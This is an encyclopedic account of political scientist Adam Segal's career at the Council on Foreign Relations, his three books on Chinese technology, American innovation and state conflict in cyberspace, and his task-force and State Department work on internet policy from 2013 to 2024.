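# Adam Segal: Career, Books and Policy Work on Technology and National Security

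## Education, arms control work and posts at the Council on Foreign Relations

Adam Segal is an American political scientist who works on Chinese technology policy and cyber conflict between states. He holds the Ira A. Lipman Chair in Emerging Technologies and National Security at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and think tank, and directs its Digital and Cyberspace Policy program. CFR listed both posts on December 2, 2026, when it released *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*, a podcast episode in which he discussed a month of computer failures at airlines, banks and government agencies. Segal has written three books, directed four CFR task forces and worked in the State Department from April 2023 to June 2024.

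Segal's early research covered the Chinese government's efforts to acquire advanced technology, apart from about two years spent on missile defense and nuclear weapons. Segal did not publish on hacking or the internet until 2010.

### Cornell, China and missile defense

Segal earned a BA in government from Cornell University in 1990 and a master's degree in international relations from Tufts University's Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy in 1993, then returned to Cornell's government department for an MA (1995) and a PhD (2000). These dates come from Segal's May 2015 CV. The CV doesn't include the dissertation title, but the subject was probably China's technology sector, since the earliest article listed, from 1993, was about China's attempt to build its own high-technology capability. In February 1996 Segal began a year as a visiting researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences,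 followed by about seven months at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Segal's first book, *Digital Dragon* (2003), compared technology firms in four cities, including Shanghai and Beijing.

From 1999 to 2001 Segal was an arms control analyst for the China Project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He worked on missile defense, nuclear weapons and Asian security, according to CFR's biography page, *Adam Segal*. Little of his output from that job is easy to trace. His CV lists two pieces on missile defense, both from May 2002, after he had moved to CFR. One was a chapter on East Asian responses to theater missile defense (systems that protect a region or troops abroad from shorter-range missiles) in a volume from Cornell's Peace Studies Program. The other was a magazine column whose title included both the question of whether the United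 States needed missile defense against the Chinese buildup and the answer "No."

A paper on a different subject, Chinese technology policy, is a better guide to Segal's thinking in those years. In *Technology Development in the New Millenium*, Naughton and Segal (2001) examined where that policy was heading. Barry Naughton was at the University of California, San Diego. Segal listed his affiliations as the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was a visiting scholar from 1998 to 2002.

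The paper is about techno-nationalism, the approach by which Japan and South Korea, through the 1980s, accepted economic costs to keep their technology independent of other countries. Naughton and Segal argued that China remained strongly techno-nationalist, even though it seemed to be moving away from this approach as central planning shrank, private and foreign firms took on larger roles, and the country was about to join the World Trade Organization. They defined techno-nationalism as an orientation toward autonomy from other states, whatever policies served it. In their view, Beijing still sought that autonomy but had changed its policies for achieving it. National champions still had to be Chinese, but they no longer had to be state-owned.

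Telecommunications equipment was their example of how the Chinese side bargained. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications first wanted AT&T, and later Nortel, as its technology partner. AT&T, busy with its court-ordered break-up, declined, and Nortel also dropped out. The ministry then shut both companies out of the domestic equipment market. ITT's Belgian company, which Alcatel later bought, accepted the deal. It made substantial technology commitments in return for guaranteed market access for its Shanghai joint venture and the right to sell imported switches. The ministry could set such terms because it controlled who sold in China. By 1988 the central government was also trying a lighter method. Under the Torch Plan, a program to turn research into high-technology manufacturing, it put in little money and acted mostly as a fund-raiser and broker. Investment still grew from 100 million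 renminbi at the start to 4.4 billion by 1992.

This argument is hard to refute, because if techno-nationalism is a goal and not a set of policies, both tighter state control and liberalisation count as evidence for it. Naughton and Segal partly answer this objection by pointing to areas that did not liberalise. Work directly related to security stayed tied to central budgets and plans, and Chinese leaders still worried about dependence on the United States in particular. That is decent evidence about motives, but weaker evidence that those motives governed what happened in ordinary commercial industries. Naughton and Segal themselves allowed that the language of Chinese policy could differ from its logic in practice.

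The security argument also drew on both of Segal's lines of work. According to that argument, China differed from Japan and South Korea partly because it expected to become a great power and because its rivalry with the United States was more immediate. Segal's weekday work on missile defense put him in a good position to notice these differences.

### CFR and its task forces

Segal joined CFR in 2001 as an Olin Fellow in Asia studies. CFR was founded in 1921 to argue against American isolationism. It had nearly 4,900 members in 2015, including officials, scholars, executives and journalists, according to its brochure *About CFR 2015*. Its think tank had more than seventy full-time and adjunct fellows in 2014. It also publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, for which Segal wrote or co-wrote six articles between 2004 and 2012. CFR takes no institutional positions on policy, so reports under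 Segal's name represent only the views of Segal and any co-authors.

Many senior posts at the Council carry a donor's name. A gift pays for an endowed chair, and the name stays with the post when the holder changes. The title shows which field the donor wanted to support, but it is a less reliable guide to what the holder works on in a given year. Segal's work has sometimes differed somewhat from the field in his title.

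CFR started its Independent Task Force program in 1995. Its *Annual Report 2014* describes the task forces as panels of experts with varied backgrounds who deliberate in private and try to reach a consensus on policy. Prominent outsiders chair the panels. The project director, usually a CFR fellow, runs the work and drafts the report, but the members alone are responsible for its contents. Segal was project director of the task force on digital policy, which John Negroponte and Samuel Palmisano chaired. He has done the same job for panels on Chinese military power, on innovation and on foreign policy for a fragmented internet. These reports may not fully reflect Segal's own opinions, since a drafter who needs the agreement of a whole panel will leave things out or put them more mildly than in a signed article.

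Companies can also join CFR, and about 163 were members in 2014. That year, Facebook joined and Google moved up to a membership tier called the President's Circle. Segal's program also began publishing that year on privacy and digital trade, subjects in which both companies had a large stake. Nothing on record links their membership to any of Segal's conclusions.

### From China studies to cyberspace

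Segal's CV lists the posts of Olin Fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) from 2001 to 2003, Maurice R. Greenberg Senior Fellow in China Studies from 2003 on, and, from 2014, also director of the digital program. The CV omits another title, Ira A. Lipman Senior Fellow for Counterterrorism and National Security Studies. *Cybersecurity and China* (2010), an event page from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives that title for Segal's lecture at the university in October 2010. The same title appears in *Dr. Adam Segal* (2011), a biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, when Segal testified before it that June. It also appears in ITIF's *Adam Segal*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The three biographies share whole phrases and probably go back to one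 CFR text, so they are hardly independent, but CFR is unlikely to have got its own fellow's title wrong for most of a year.

Segal had the Greenberg title again by February 2013, when the online magazine ChinaFile used it in *Cyber Attacks* (2013), a discussion of how Washington should respond to Chinese hacking. Segal argued there that "the time for naming and shaming has passed" because public accusations were clearly not working. The US government nevertheless went further in May 2014, charging Chinese military officials with cyber espionage. Three weeks later, Segal published a post whose title, as it appears in CFR's list of his writing, describes the who, how and why of Chinese espionage as known but the "What to Do" as missing.

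Segal also led CFR's Cyberconflict and Cybersecurity Initiative, most likely in 2012 or 2013. An undated Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists author page, *Adam Segal*, lists the initiative alongside the Greenberg fellowship and a "recent" book from 2011. A speaker's biography from the 2014 Cyber Dialogue conference lists Segal as director of the Program on Digital and Cyberspace Policy. The initiative appears to have been the program's forerunner.

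Segal moved to his present post, the Lipman Chair, in 2016 or early 2017. The Aspen Ideas festival's biography, *Adam Segal*, lists the Greenberg title alongside his 2016 book, *The Hacked World Order*, while the Journal of International Affairs used the new title in its author note, *Adam Segal*, for a 2016–17 issue. No source gives an exact date for this change or for the founding of the digital program.

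Segal's posts moved from China studies to counterterrorism, back to China studies, and then, in about 2016, to emerging technologies. His publications turned to technology and security much earlier. No article or column on his CV from before 2010 has hacking or the internet in its title. In January 2010 he wrote "The Chinese Internet Century" for *Foreign Policy*, and in February he wrote a piece about Google with Robert Knake, a cybersecurity specialist. For the next two years he published on both innovation and hacking. All nine of his articles, chapters and reports dated 2012 to 2014 concern cyberspace, so his research had shifted about four years before he took the emerging technologies chair.

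Segal's teaching also shifted from Chinese foreign policy to cybersecurity. As an adjunct assistant professor, Segal taught Chinese foreign policy at Vassar College in spring 2003 and at Columbia University in spring 2004. In fall 2023, while at the State Department, Segal taught at Columbia again, leading a seminar on cyber conflict and cybersecurity in the Indo-Pacific. According to Columbia's class directory, the seminar compared policies and institutions across the region and covered information operations, crime and the slow growth of norms for state behaviour. China became one of several states whose online conduct Segal studied, and remained the one Segal knew best.

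### The Digital and Cyberspace Policy program

The program's first regular product was a blog, Net Politics, which opened on October 21, 2014. CFR presented Segal as the blog's lead author in *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*. Early posts discussed whether the United States could hack into China's power grid and why a recent conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, had not turned into a fight over control of the internet. The blog also published interviews, including one with Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman.

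In the opening post on *Net Politics*, Segal questioned the popular idea of a "digital cold war" between governments that want a stronger role for the state online and those that would leave the internet to a mix of companies, engineers, civil society and states. He thought this too simple, because many countries move between the camps depending on the issue. Some developing states regarded the existing institutions as illegitimate but did not want to align too closely with China or Russia. Some American allies wanted change because they feared that Washington could exploit the dominance of American companies. Four months later Segal gave a lecture titled "The Digital Cold War between the U.S and China". The post and the lecture title are consistent if the phrase applies only to those two countries, though its use suggests that the metaphor was hard to give up.

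By April 2015 Segal was posting a news summary, Cyber Week in Review, every Friday. That month CFR also launched Cyber Briefs, a series of short policy papers that later covered Russian information operations on social media and American privacy law. The program also keeps a database of hacking by states, the Cyber Operations Tracker, and CFR announced new entries to it in February 2018. The tracker can include only operations that someone has made public, so it shows what victims and security companies disclose more reliably than what states do.

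The program recruits from government and universities. Knake, who had been Segal's co-author five years earlier, joined in March 2015. He had been director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2011 to 2015, where he was responsible for developing presidential policy on cybersecurity, as Segal wrote in *Robert Knake Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*. David Fidler, a professor of international law at Indiana University, joined to write about legal issues, as Segal announced in *David Fidler Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*. Segal himself left the think tank for government in 2023 and returned the next year.

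Net Politics began by covering cybersecurity, digital trade, privacy and internet governance. CFR's page for the *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* now also lists the governance of artificial intelligence and the relationship between governments and technology companies. Tony Oweke, one of three fellows shown there with Segal, works on artificial intelligence. The program's experts also write longer reports. The most recent one Segal co-wrote, *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026), is about Chinese hacking of American networks.

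Outside CFR, Segal sits on the advisory committee of Cornell's Reppy Institute, named after Judith Reppy, who co-edited the 2002 volume that includes his chapter on missile defense. He is an affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, according to Stanford CISAC's *Adam Segal*, and was a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution in June and July 2015. He also teaches in Seminar XXI, an MIT program on national security policy, according to MIT Seminar XXI's *Adam Segal Session Overview*. In spring 2026, he was a Richard von Weizsäcker Distinguished Visitor at the American Academy in Berlin.

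## Three books on Chinese technology, American innovation and conflict in cyberspace

Segal's books came out in 2003, 2011 and 2016. There is no sign of a fourth, and CFR still credited Segal with three in February 2025, in the podcast episode *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*. All three deal in some way with how far a government can steer technology that companies develop and run.

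### Digital Dragon (2003)

Segal's first book is about whether China could build a high-technology sector of its own. Segal argued that without one, China would have a large economy but not a modern one, and would never match Japan or the United States as an economic or military power. The book relies mostly on published Chinese sources and interviews with entrepreneurs and local officials in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Xi'an. Many of the interviews appear to date from 1996 to 1998, when Segal was working on a doctorate at Cornell.

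The companies in the book belong to a category that Chinese officials invented, *minying* enterprises. The usual translation, "nongovernmental", is a little misleading. Segal (2004) explained in *Minying Enterprises and High-Technology Zones* that the word originally described how a firm was organised, regardless of who owned it. People with technical training founded these firms and bore the profits and losses. The firms stood outside the state plan, and no supervising agency had a presumptive right to interfere in their business. The state could still own them, and in 1997 it owned about 20 percent of them. By the end of 2001 it owned 6.3 percent, while 24.2 percent had private or individual owners and almost half had adopted shareholding.

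The new category addressed a weakness of China's Soviet-style system, in which institutes did research, factories made things, and little passed between them. In 1985 the Communist Party's leadership cut the institutes' budgets and encouraged institutes and universities to start businesses to make up the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences often lent the start-up capital, and its spin-offs typically used the academy's inventions, buildings and staff. Legend, the computer company now called Lenovo, began this way in 1984. Nobody had settled who owned the technology. Segal thought this helped at first, because strict property rights would have kept inventions inside the academy. Later it became a handicap, and he listed unclear property rights and a shortage of capital among the sector's main weaknesses.

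National policy was vague about what these firms were, so each city's officials interpreted it in their own way. Segal compared how the four local governments invested in the firms, regulated their property rights and supervised them. In *China's "New Regionalism"*, a review of six books on China's regional economies, Rithmire (2014) identifies two parts to Segal's explanation of why the governments behaved differently. One is the institutions each city inherited from the planned economy. The other is local culture, meaning the beliefs officials shared about how to organise a business and how it should deal with the government.

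Officials in Beijing gave entrepreneurs some guidance but otherwise mostly left them alone. They even boasted that between 1989 and 1993, 200 firms failed each year and 300 new ones replaced them. Shanghai's officials cared more about large state-owned business groups, and Segal titled his chapter on the city "Small Enterprises in a Big Enterprise Town". The officials gave smaller firms loans and investment but also meddled in their management. In Segal's account, they kept acting as planners after the central government had stopped asking them to.

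The two cities also attracted different entrepreneurs. In 1996 a third of the people working in Shanghai's minying firms were retired officials, according to figures Segal collected. In Beijing only 5 percent were retirees, so nearly everyone had either given up a state job and its benefits or never had one. Beijing led the country in software exports from 1996 to 2001 and in internet start-ups. In Shanghai, the six largest state-owned groups produced 87 percent of the information technology sector's output in 2000.

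Shanghai still became China's largest producer of semiconductors, and it did very well in cars. Segal and Thun (2001), in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, had already compared Beijing and Shanghai in two sectors and concluded that success depends on how well local institutions fit the needs of a particular industry. Close coordination by the city government suited car-making, where Shanghai had to build up a network of local suppliers, but hurt small computer firms. This is probably the best evidence for Segal's thesis, because if one city were simply richer or better governed, it should have won in both industries.

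Eric Thun, who had studied the car industry, reviewed the book for *Pacific Affairs* in 2004 and was persuaded by Segal's main argument, that the state, specifically the local state, had played a key role in Chinese technology. Thun had been Segal's co-author three years earlier, so his praise carries less weight than an independent reviewer's. Lucian Pye also reviewed the book favourably in CFR's own *Foreign Affairs* and singled out Beijing's lead over Shanghai as one of its most surprising findings. Cong Cao observed in *The China Quarterly* that the book is more about policies towards high-tech enterprises than about the enterprises themselves. This is a limitation, because showing that a policy made firms succeed requires evidence about the firms.

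Rithmire mainly objects to the book's comparison of cities. Shanghai has the rank of a province and answers directly to the central government, while Xi'an does not, so the two are not really comparable. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou may also be among China's least typical cities, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Rithmire also thinks this whole group of books relies too heavily on "socialist legacies" without specifying how old habits survive or what would end them. These are good objections to drawing a general theory from the book, but they are weaker against the contrast between Beijing and Shanghai, which have the same rank.

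Beijing's enormous head start in science is a bigger problem for that contrast. Cao (2004) pointed out in *Zhongguancun and China's High-Tech Parks in Transition* that the city's technology district, Zhongguancun, contained Beijing and Tsinghua universities and more than 200 research institutes. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of policy from that of having so many scientists nearby. Xi'an provides some evidence that policy mattered, because it also has many universities and much defence research, yet its firms languished under a local government that meddled much as Shanghai's did.

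Beijing's success can also be overstated. Cao found that many firms in the Chinese parks were reluctant to risk relying on their own innovations when imported technology and cheap labour brought quicker returns. He also noted that Zhongguancun's "Electronics Street" had once been known as "Crook Street". Segal largely agreed. Minying firms nationally spent 2.62 percent of their income on research and development, compared with the 10 percent of sales common among firms in rich countries, and Segal did not expect them to become the main force in Chinese technology soon.

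The ranking of the cities also depends on the measure. In a table for 2002 in Segal's 2004 chapter, Shanghai's minying firms had a total income of 252 billion renminbi, compared with 250 billion for Beijing's, and three provinces were ahead of both. In another table, Beijing's high-tech park had more than twice the income of Shanghai's. Income is a poor guide to innovation because much of it came from reselling other companies' products, with estimates ranging from 20 to 70 percent.

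Beijing went on to produce Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance, which fits the book well. But Huawei, Tencent and BYD come from Shenzhen and Alibaba from Hangzhou, and Segal had studied neither city. The omission was understandable for research done in the 1990s, though by 2003 Huawei was already seventh on the list of top Chinese electronics firms that Segal printed with the chapter.

### Advantage (2011)

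In the 2004 chapter, Segal wrote that China's technology zones would have to stop competing through tax breaks and turn to "software" issues, by which he meant institutions, government service and efficient policy. This idea became central to his book *Advantage* (Segal, 2011), where he applied it to whole countries and asked whether the United States could keep its technological lead as China and India rose.

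The "hardware" of innovation is what a country can buy or build, such as laboratories, communications networks, research budgets and a supply of engineers. Segal also counted low-cost labour. The "software" is the political, social and cultural arrangements that move an idea from the laboratory to the market. SSTI, an American nonprofit that promotes regional technology economies, summarised the American version as individualism, social mobility, entrepreneurship, few barriers to entering a market and a tolerance for risk. An engineer with an idea can therefore quit a job, find investors, sell a product without first winning over a ministry, and try again if the company fails.

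Segal accepted that Asia was catching up fast on hardware. Chinese universities awarded only a few hundred doctorates in 1987, but two decades later China had 36,247 doctoral students, about 63 percent of them in science and engineering, according to a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Advantage*. Segal expected China and India to overtake the United States in several areas of science and technology. But he thought both countries were held back, India by bureaucracy and overregulation and China by state control and a lack of transparency. Segal's earlier work gives an example of the resulting gap between research and the market. By one Chinese analyst's estimate, Zhongguancun produced almost 3,000 "scientific achievements" a year, but at most a tenth of them reached the market, partly because China lacked people who could introduce inventors to investors.

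In *Advantage*, Segal advised the United States to protect and improve its software and not get drawn into an "arms race" over hardware. He proposed, for example, issuing more H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. Publishers Weekly found some of his other prescriptions vague, while Reim, in another review, thought that they formed a cohesive framework running from education to immigration. Samuel, reviewing the book for an Indian defence institute, placed it in a long line of works about America's preoccupation with staying first in technology.

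The distinction is hard to test because software, unlike engineers or research spending, has no agreed measure. Readers may therefore infer good software from success and bad software from failure, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. Testing it means asking whether a country with the "wrong" institutions can still take the lead in important industries, and whether institutions change slowly enough to justify the book's optimism about America.

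Rob Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, was an obvious opponent. He has argued for years that China's subsidies and its pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology seriously damage American industry. If he is right, a country can lose an industry while its innovation culture is still strong. Segal and Atkinson debated the threat from China's innovation policies on May 2, 2011, at an event that ITIF listed as "China is Not Simply the Latest Paper Tiger", which sounds much more like Atkinson's position than Segal's.

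"The idea that China can't innovate, that's no longer the case", Segal said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in 2025, but he added that innovation was not happening on the scale the Chinese state wanted. China had spent years trying to copy the environment of Silicon Valley and had found this much harder than expected, partly because the state still played such a large role. That qualification is close to the argument of *Advantage*, and the book had never claimed that China was incapable of innovation, so the 2025 statement is not a straightforward retraction.

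Two other remarks from the same conversation fit the book less well. One was that China had become a leader in electric vehicles and batteries through many small improvements in manufacturing, which suggests that a country can come to lead a large industry through hardware and persistence, without a Silicon Valley. The other was that American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, had pushed Chinese universities and state laboratories to work with companies. Professors had previously looked down on such work. The 1985 reform was supposed to close this gap between research and industry, and outside pressure seems to have narrowed it in a few years. Segal was largely right about what China lacked in 2011, but he may have expected those weaknesses to last longer than they did.

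### The Hacked World Order (2016)

Segal's third book is about states that use computer networks against one another. Segal says a new period in international politics began between June 2012 and June 2013, which he calls "Year Zero". In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the United States was responsible for Stuxnet, a computer worm that had destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. That December, governments meeting in Dubai split over whether a UN telecommunications treaty should give states a larger role in running the internet. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents describing the agency's worldwide surveillance.

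States had been hacking each other for years before Segal's Year Zero, and researchers had discovered Stuxnet in 2010. The main change in Year Zero was that the hacking became common knowledge. Governments could no longer pretend that the internet was separate from ordinary power politics, and they began to assert control over it openly. The exact date is somewhat arbitrary, but it marks a real change in how governments justified their policies.

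Henry Farrell, a political scientist then at George Washington University, gave the fullest account of the book's argument in *A Review of Adam Segal's The Hacked World Order*, published in Lawfare. He called the book "by far the best" of the recent books on cybersecurity. In Segal's view, the states that matter are those that can carry out offensive operations. He considers only the United States and China true superpowers in cyberspace. Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel, Germany, France, Iran and North Korea are actual or potential players, and everyone else struggles to defend against them.

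These states use their cyber abilities mostly to spy. Sometimes they coerce, as the United States did with Stuxnet and as North Korea did in 2014, when it attacked Sony Pictures over a comedy about its leader. They also steal commercial secrets, press for trade rules that favour their own companies, and try to influence foreign publics through social media. The book came out in February 2016, a few months before Russian intelligence officers arranged the leak of stolen Democratic Party emails during the American presidential election. The leak supported Segal's decision to treat manipulation, as well as attacks on machines, as a form of conflict. It fits less well with the book's ranking of Russia as a second-tier power, because the operation needed no exotic technology and probably had more political effect in the United States than anything China had done online.

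Segal's more original claim is that private companies now own most of what an attacker would want to hit, whereas governments controlled the weapons and the systems that supported them during the Cold War. If someone attacks an electricity grid, the government may have no access to it and little idea of how it works, while the company may not know that it is a target or how to defend itself. Industry doesn't want to pay for expensive defences that may not work. Politicians turned to a cheaper option, having companies and the government share information about threats, but civil liberties groups objected that officials might use the information against innocent people. The technological sophistication that makes the United States powerful also gives its enemies more to attack.

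The Snowden affair shows how companies can turn from an asset into a problem. For years a large share of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies and territory. Segal quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who called surveillance under these conditions a "home game for us". American officials could promote an open internet, which helped American firms win customers abroad, while also exploiting those firms' position to collect intelligence. According to Lawfare's reviewer, they thought they could do both indefinitely.

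The leaks broke this arrangement. Foreign customers began to associate American companies with the NSA, and the companies lost business. Their interests then began to separate from those of the security agencies, or in Segal's word to become "unzipped". A firm that operates in dozens of countries has to satisfy courts and customers in all of them, while an American intelligence agency does not. European judges and privacy campaigners noticed that they could put pressure on Washington through the companies. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, under which thousands of American firms transferred Europeans' personal data to the United States, in a case that an Austrian law student had started after reading about Snowden's documents.

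Washington's reassurances made things worse. President Obama told Americans in June 2013 that the internet program did not apply to US citizens or to people living in the United States. He meant to calm voters at home, but his statement confirmed to German and Brazilian customers of American email services that the program was aimed at them.

Surveillance also strengthened the case for digital sovereignty, the claim that a state should control the networks, data and content within its borders. Chinese officials call it cyber sovereignty and use it to defend censorship and rules on where companies store data. European governments generally wanted something narrower, mainly legal protection for their citizens' data and less dependence on American firms. The two versions have very different consequences for free speech, but a law requiring companies to keep data inside the country can serve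 either one. After Snowden's disclosures, American diplomats found it much harder to dismiss all such laws as the work of authoritarian governments. The wish for autonomy resembles the techno-nationalism that Naughton and Segal had described in China in 2001, but now some of America's allies shared it.

Segal offered ways to limit these conflicts but no grand solution, and Farrell expected many readers to find the proposals unambitious. Farrell's own concern was that data about people in one democracy constantly flows through others, while legal protection against surveillance mostly stops at the border. Farrell argued that the United States could do little to reassure other democracies unless it fundamentally rethought that mismatch. Events have so far supported this argument. The United States and the European Union replaced Safe Harbor with Privacy Shield in 2016, but the European Court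 of Justice struck that down too in 2020, again because of American surveillance. They adopted a third agreement in 2023.

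## From an open internet to digital solidarity

Segal has worked on three efforts to define US goals for the global internet. He directed CFR task forces in 2013 and 2022, and in 2024 he led the State Department's work on an official strategy. The 2013 task force wanted the internet to stay open everywhere. The 2022 task force concluded that this approach had failed and that the United States should preserve what openness it could among friendly countries. The State Department still wanted an open internet, but hoped to win governments over by helping them build and defend their networks. The 2013 and 2022 reports present the panels' conclusions, and members endorsed the general thrust of each report but not necessarily every finding.

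Segal also directed two task forces on other subjects. *Chinese Military Power* (2003) found that China was at least two decades behind the United States in military technology, and that the American lead would last if Washington kept investing. *Innovation and National Security* (2019) found that the United States risked losing its technological lead, and advised raising federal research spending from about 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP. That advice was the panel's and not necessarily Segal's, and it is a little at odds with *Advantage*, where he had warned against a race over research budgets and other "hardware".

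### Defending the open internet in 2013

John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, and Samuel Palmisano, a former head of IBM, chaired the first internet task force. It met for a year and published its report on June 6, 2013, about a day after the first newspaper story based on Snowden's documents. The members had written the report without knowing about the documents.

The members worried that governments were using the threat of cyberattacks to justify restricting information and dividing the internet along national lines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet*. They also thought time for American leadership was running out. But they expected the number of people online to double to five billion by the end of the decade, and believed Washington could still persuade the new users that an open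 internet was in everyone's interest.

The next day, Segal set out the plan's four parts in *Defending an Open, Global Internet*. Washington would form a cyber alliance with like-minded governments, companies and nongovernmental organisations. Future trade agreements would aim to protect intellectual property, privacy and the flow of data across borders. Diplomats would defend the system in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions about the internet with governments, and would give emerging powers a larger part in it. American industry would lead the defence against attacks. Segal's CFR colleague Stewart Patrick counted about ninety recommendations in all in *The Future of Internet Governance*.

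Segal's summary also contains an early version of the 2024 strategy. China had spent almost three years preparing for the 2012 Dubai conference on the UN telecommunications treaty, while Washington named the head of its delegation only about four months beforehand. Segal thought some countries signed the treaty because they lacked technical expertise, not because they sympathised with censorship, and that American help might change their position.

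The panel thought a steady run of thefts and disruptions was more likely than a single crippling attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of the launch, Segal said only a few states, probably including Russia, China and Israel, could carry out a sudden disabling strike, and the risk of retaliation would deter them unless a military crisis was already under way. He was more concerned about attacks that seemed to come from Iran and about how fast their methods were spreading. One attack had disabled 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Segal thought traditional arms control was hopeless because anyone with a thumb drive had a potential weapon, but he thought states might gradually agree on norms.

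The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies how the internet is run, welcomed the panel's attempt to treat trade, free expression and security together but found "no powerful new ideas". It also thought the panel contradicted itself by opposing state control of the internet while seeking to strengthen the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses. The group thought American negotiators had undermined the case for free data flows by tying it to strict copyright and patent rules. It also doubted that Europeans would accept a data-transfer deal after Snowden's disclosures, and the fate of Privacy Shield partly bore this out.

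In *New CFR Report on "Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet"*, Waxman (2013), a Columbia law professor, supported building norms with like-minded partners, which he and Segal had argued for before. But he asked what a ban on commercial espionage would contain and how anyone would enforce it. China and the United States reached an agreement on such espionage in 2015. As Segal (2022) acknowledged in *From Defending the Open Internet to Confronting the Reality*, China stopped for about a year and then resumed.

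### Giving up on it in 2022

Robert Knake started the second internet task force at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and Segal took over when Knake returned to government. Nathaniel Fick, from the software company Elastic, and Jami Miscik, from the consulting firm Kissinger Associates, chaired the task force. CFR's president, Richard Haass, named Segal as the author of its report, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022). The report's first finding is that "the era of the global internet is over."

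The evidence is mostly about content, data and law. China censors traffic entering and leaving the country. A 2019 Russian law requires annual tests of whether the domestic network can disconnect from the rest of the world. Democracies had also tightened control. Germany could fine platforms up to €50 million for failing to remove plainly criminal content within 24 hours, and Indian officials suspended internet access as many as 164 times in 2019 and 2020.

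The panel wrote that a growing number of states were choosing to disconnect entirely. It cited Access Now, a digital rights group, which counted 196 internet shutdowns in 25 countries in 2018 and 182 in 34 countries in 2021. More governments were shutting down the internet, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the number of shutdowns fell slightly and most shutdowns are temporary.

The panel wanted the United States to form a coalition that would preserve, "to the greatest degree possible", a trusted and protected communications platform. The partners would sign a digital trade agreement, adopt privacy rules compatible with Europe's, set up an international cybercrime centre and help poorer countries with cyber aid and infrastructure. The panel said the coalition would be based on trusted data flows and open technical standards, and would not be an alliance of democracies.

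Segal thought that the report made similar recommendations to the 2013 one, but with "drastically different expectations". He said the 2013 task force had been blind to the threat that disinformation and foreign influence operations posed to democracies. Its members, writing before the Snowden affair, had also been more confident about working with technology companies. In 2013 China was not yet a global supplier of 5G equipment, and TikTok did not exist.

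The panels differed most over norms. The 2013 panel wanted the leading nations to agree on rules of conduct. The 2022 panel found norms "more useful in binding friends together than in constraining adversaries", and concluded that indictments and sanctions had not stopped state-backed hackers. It still proposed a few limits that states might keep out of self-interest. The United States would declare that it would not carry out destructive attacks on elections or the financial system, and would discuss with China and Russia limits on hacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. A state that finds an intruder in those systems cannot easily tell spying from an attempt to disable its weapons, so in a crisis it might fire first for fear of losing the ability to fire.

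Only Segal, Joseph Nye and Neal Pollard sat on both panels, so some of the change in outlook may reflect the different membership. No member of the second panel recorded a dissent, but the Council on Foreign Relations printed comments by Nye and Pollard with the report. Nye, a Harvard political scientist, was more hopeful about norms. He noted that governments took two to three decades after Hiroshima to reach agreements on nuclear weapons, and he wanted a norm protecting the internet's core infrastructure. Pollard qualified the finding that cybercrime is a national security threat. He wrote that most cybercrime did not yet endanger the country's territory or political system, but that a fragmented internet would let hostile governments shelter criminals until cybercrime became that serious.

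The strongest public criticism came in *In Defense of the Global, Open Internet* by Pielemeier and Riley (2022), two former State Department officials who had worked on internet freedom. They accepted many of the recommendations but thought the new goal was a serious mistake. They argued that most governments had not yet chosen between an open and an authoritarian approach, and that Washington might push them towards the authoritarian one if it treated division as inevitable. A coalition limited to friendly countries would also abandon people in closed countries who were trying to use the internet to exercise their rights. They added that the internet's basic protocols exist to keep networks connected, whatever governments do to the content.

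The two sides partly meant different things by "global internet". Most of its networks still connect, as the critics said, although the panel was right that no common set of rules covers them. But the critics' point about undecided governments doesn't depend on the definition, and the panel had no good answer to it. A coalition that offers privileges to its members has to exclude somebody, even if it is not an alliance of democracies. Pielemeier and Riley also complained that the panel included no digital rights activists, and its membership list has two people from Google and several investors but nobody from a digital rights group. Segal does not appear to have replied to them in print, though the strategy he worked on next moved somewhat towards their position.

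### The State Department strategy

Both panels had recommended a cyber bureau in the State Department led by a Senate-confirmed ambassador. The department opened its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, and President Biden nominated Fick to lead it a week before the second panel published its report. Segal became a senior adviser there in April 2023, his first job in government, and stayed until June 2024.

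The result was the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, released in May 2024. Its central idea is digital solidarity, in which countries work towards shared goals, help one another build their digital systems and support one another after attacks. The department credited the idea to Pablo Chavez, who proposed it in a June 2022 article.

The strategy has three principles. The department would offer a positive vision of digital technology based on international law and human rights, rather than only warn countries about Russia and China. It would combine cybersecurity with development and innovation from the start, because security is hard to add to a network after it is built. It would also use diplomacy across the whole tech stack, from undersea cables to AI. Segal told Federal News Network that the last public strategy of this kind, about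 ten years earlier, had focused on internet technologies.

The department divided the work into four areas:

- building open and secure infrastructure, such as 5G networks, cables, data centres and satellites;
- bringing partners' rules on data and new technologies closer together;
- promoting responsible conduct by states and countering attacks and ransomware;
- helping other countries develop their own digital policies, skills and defences.

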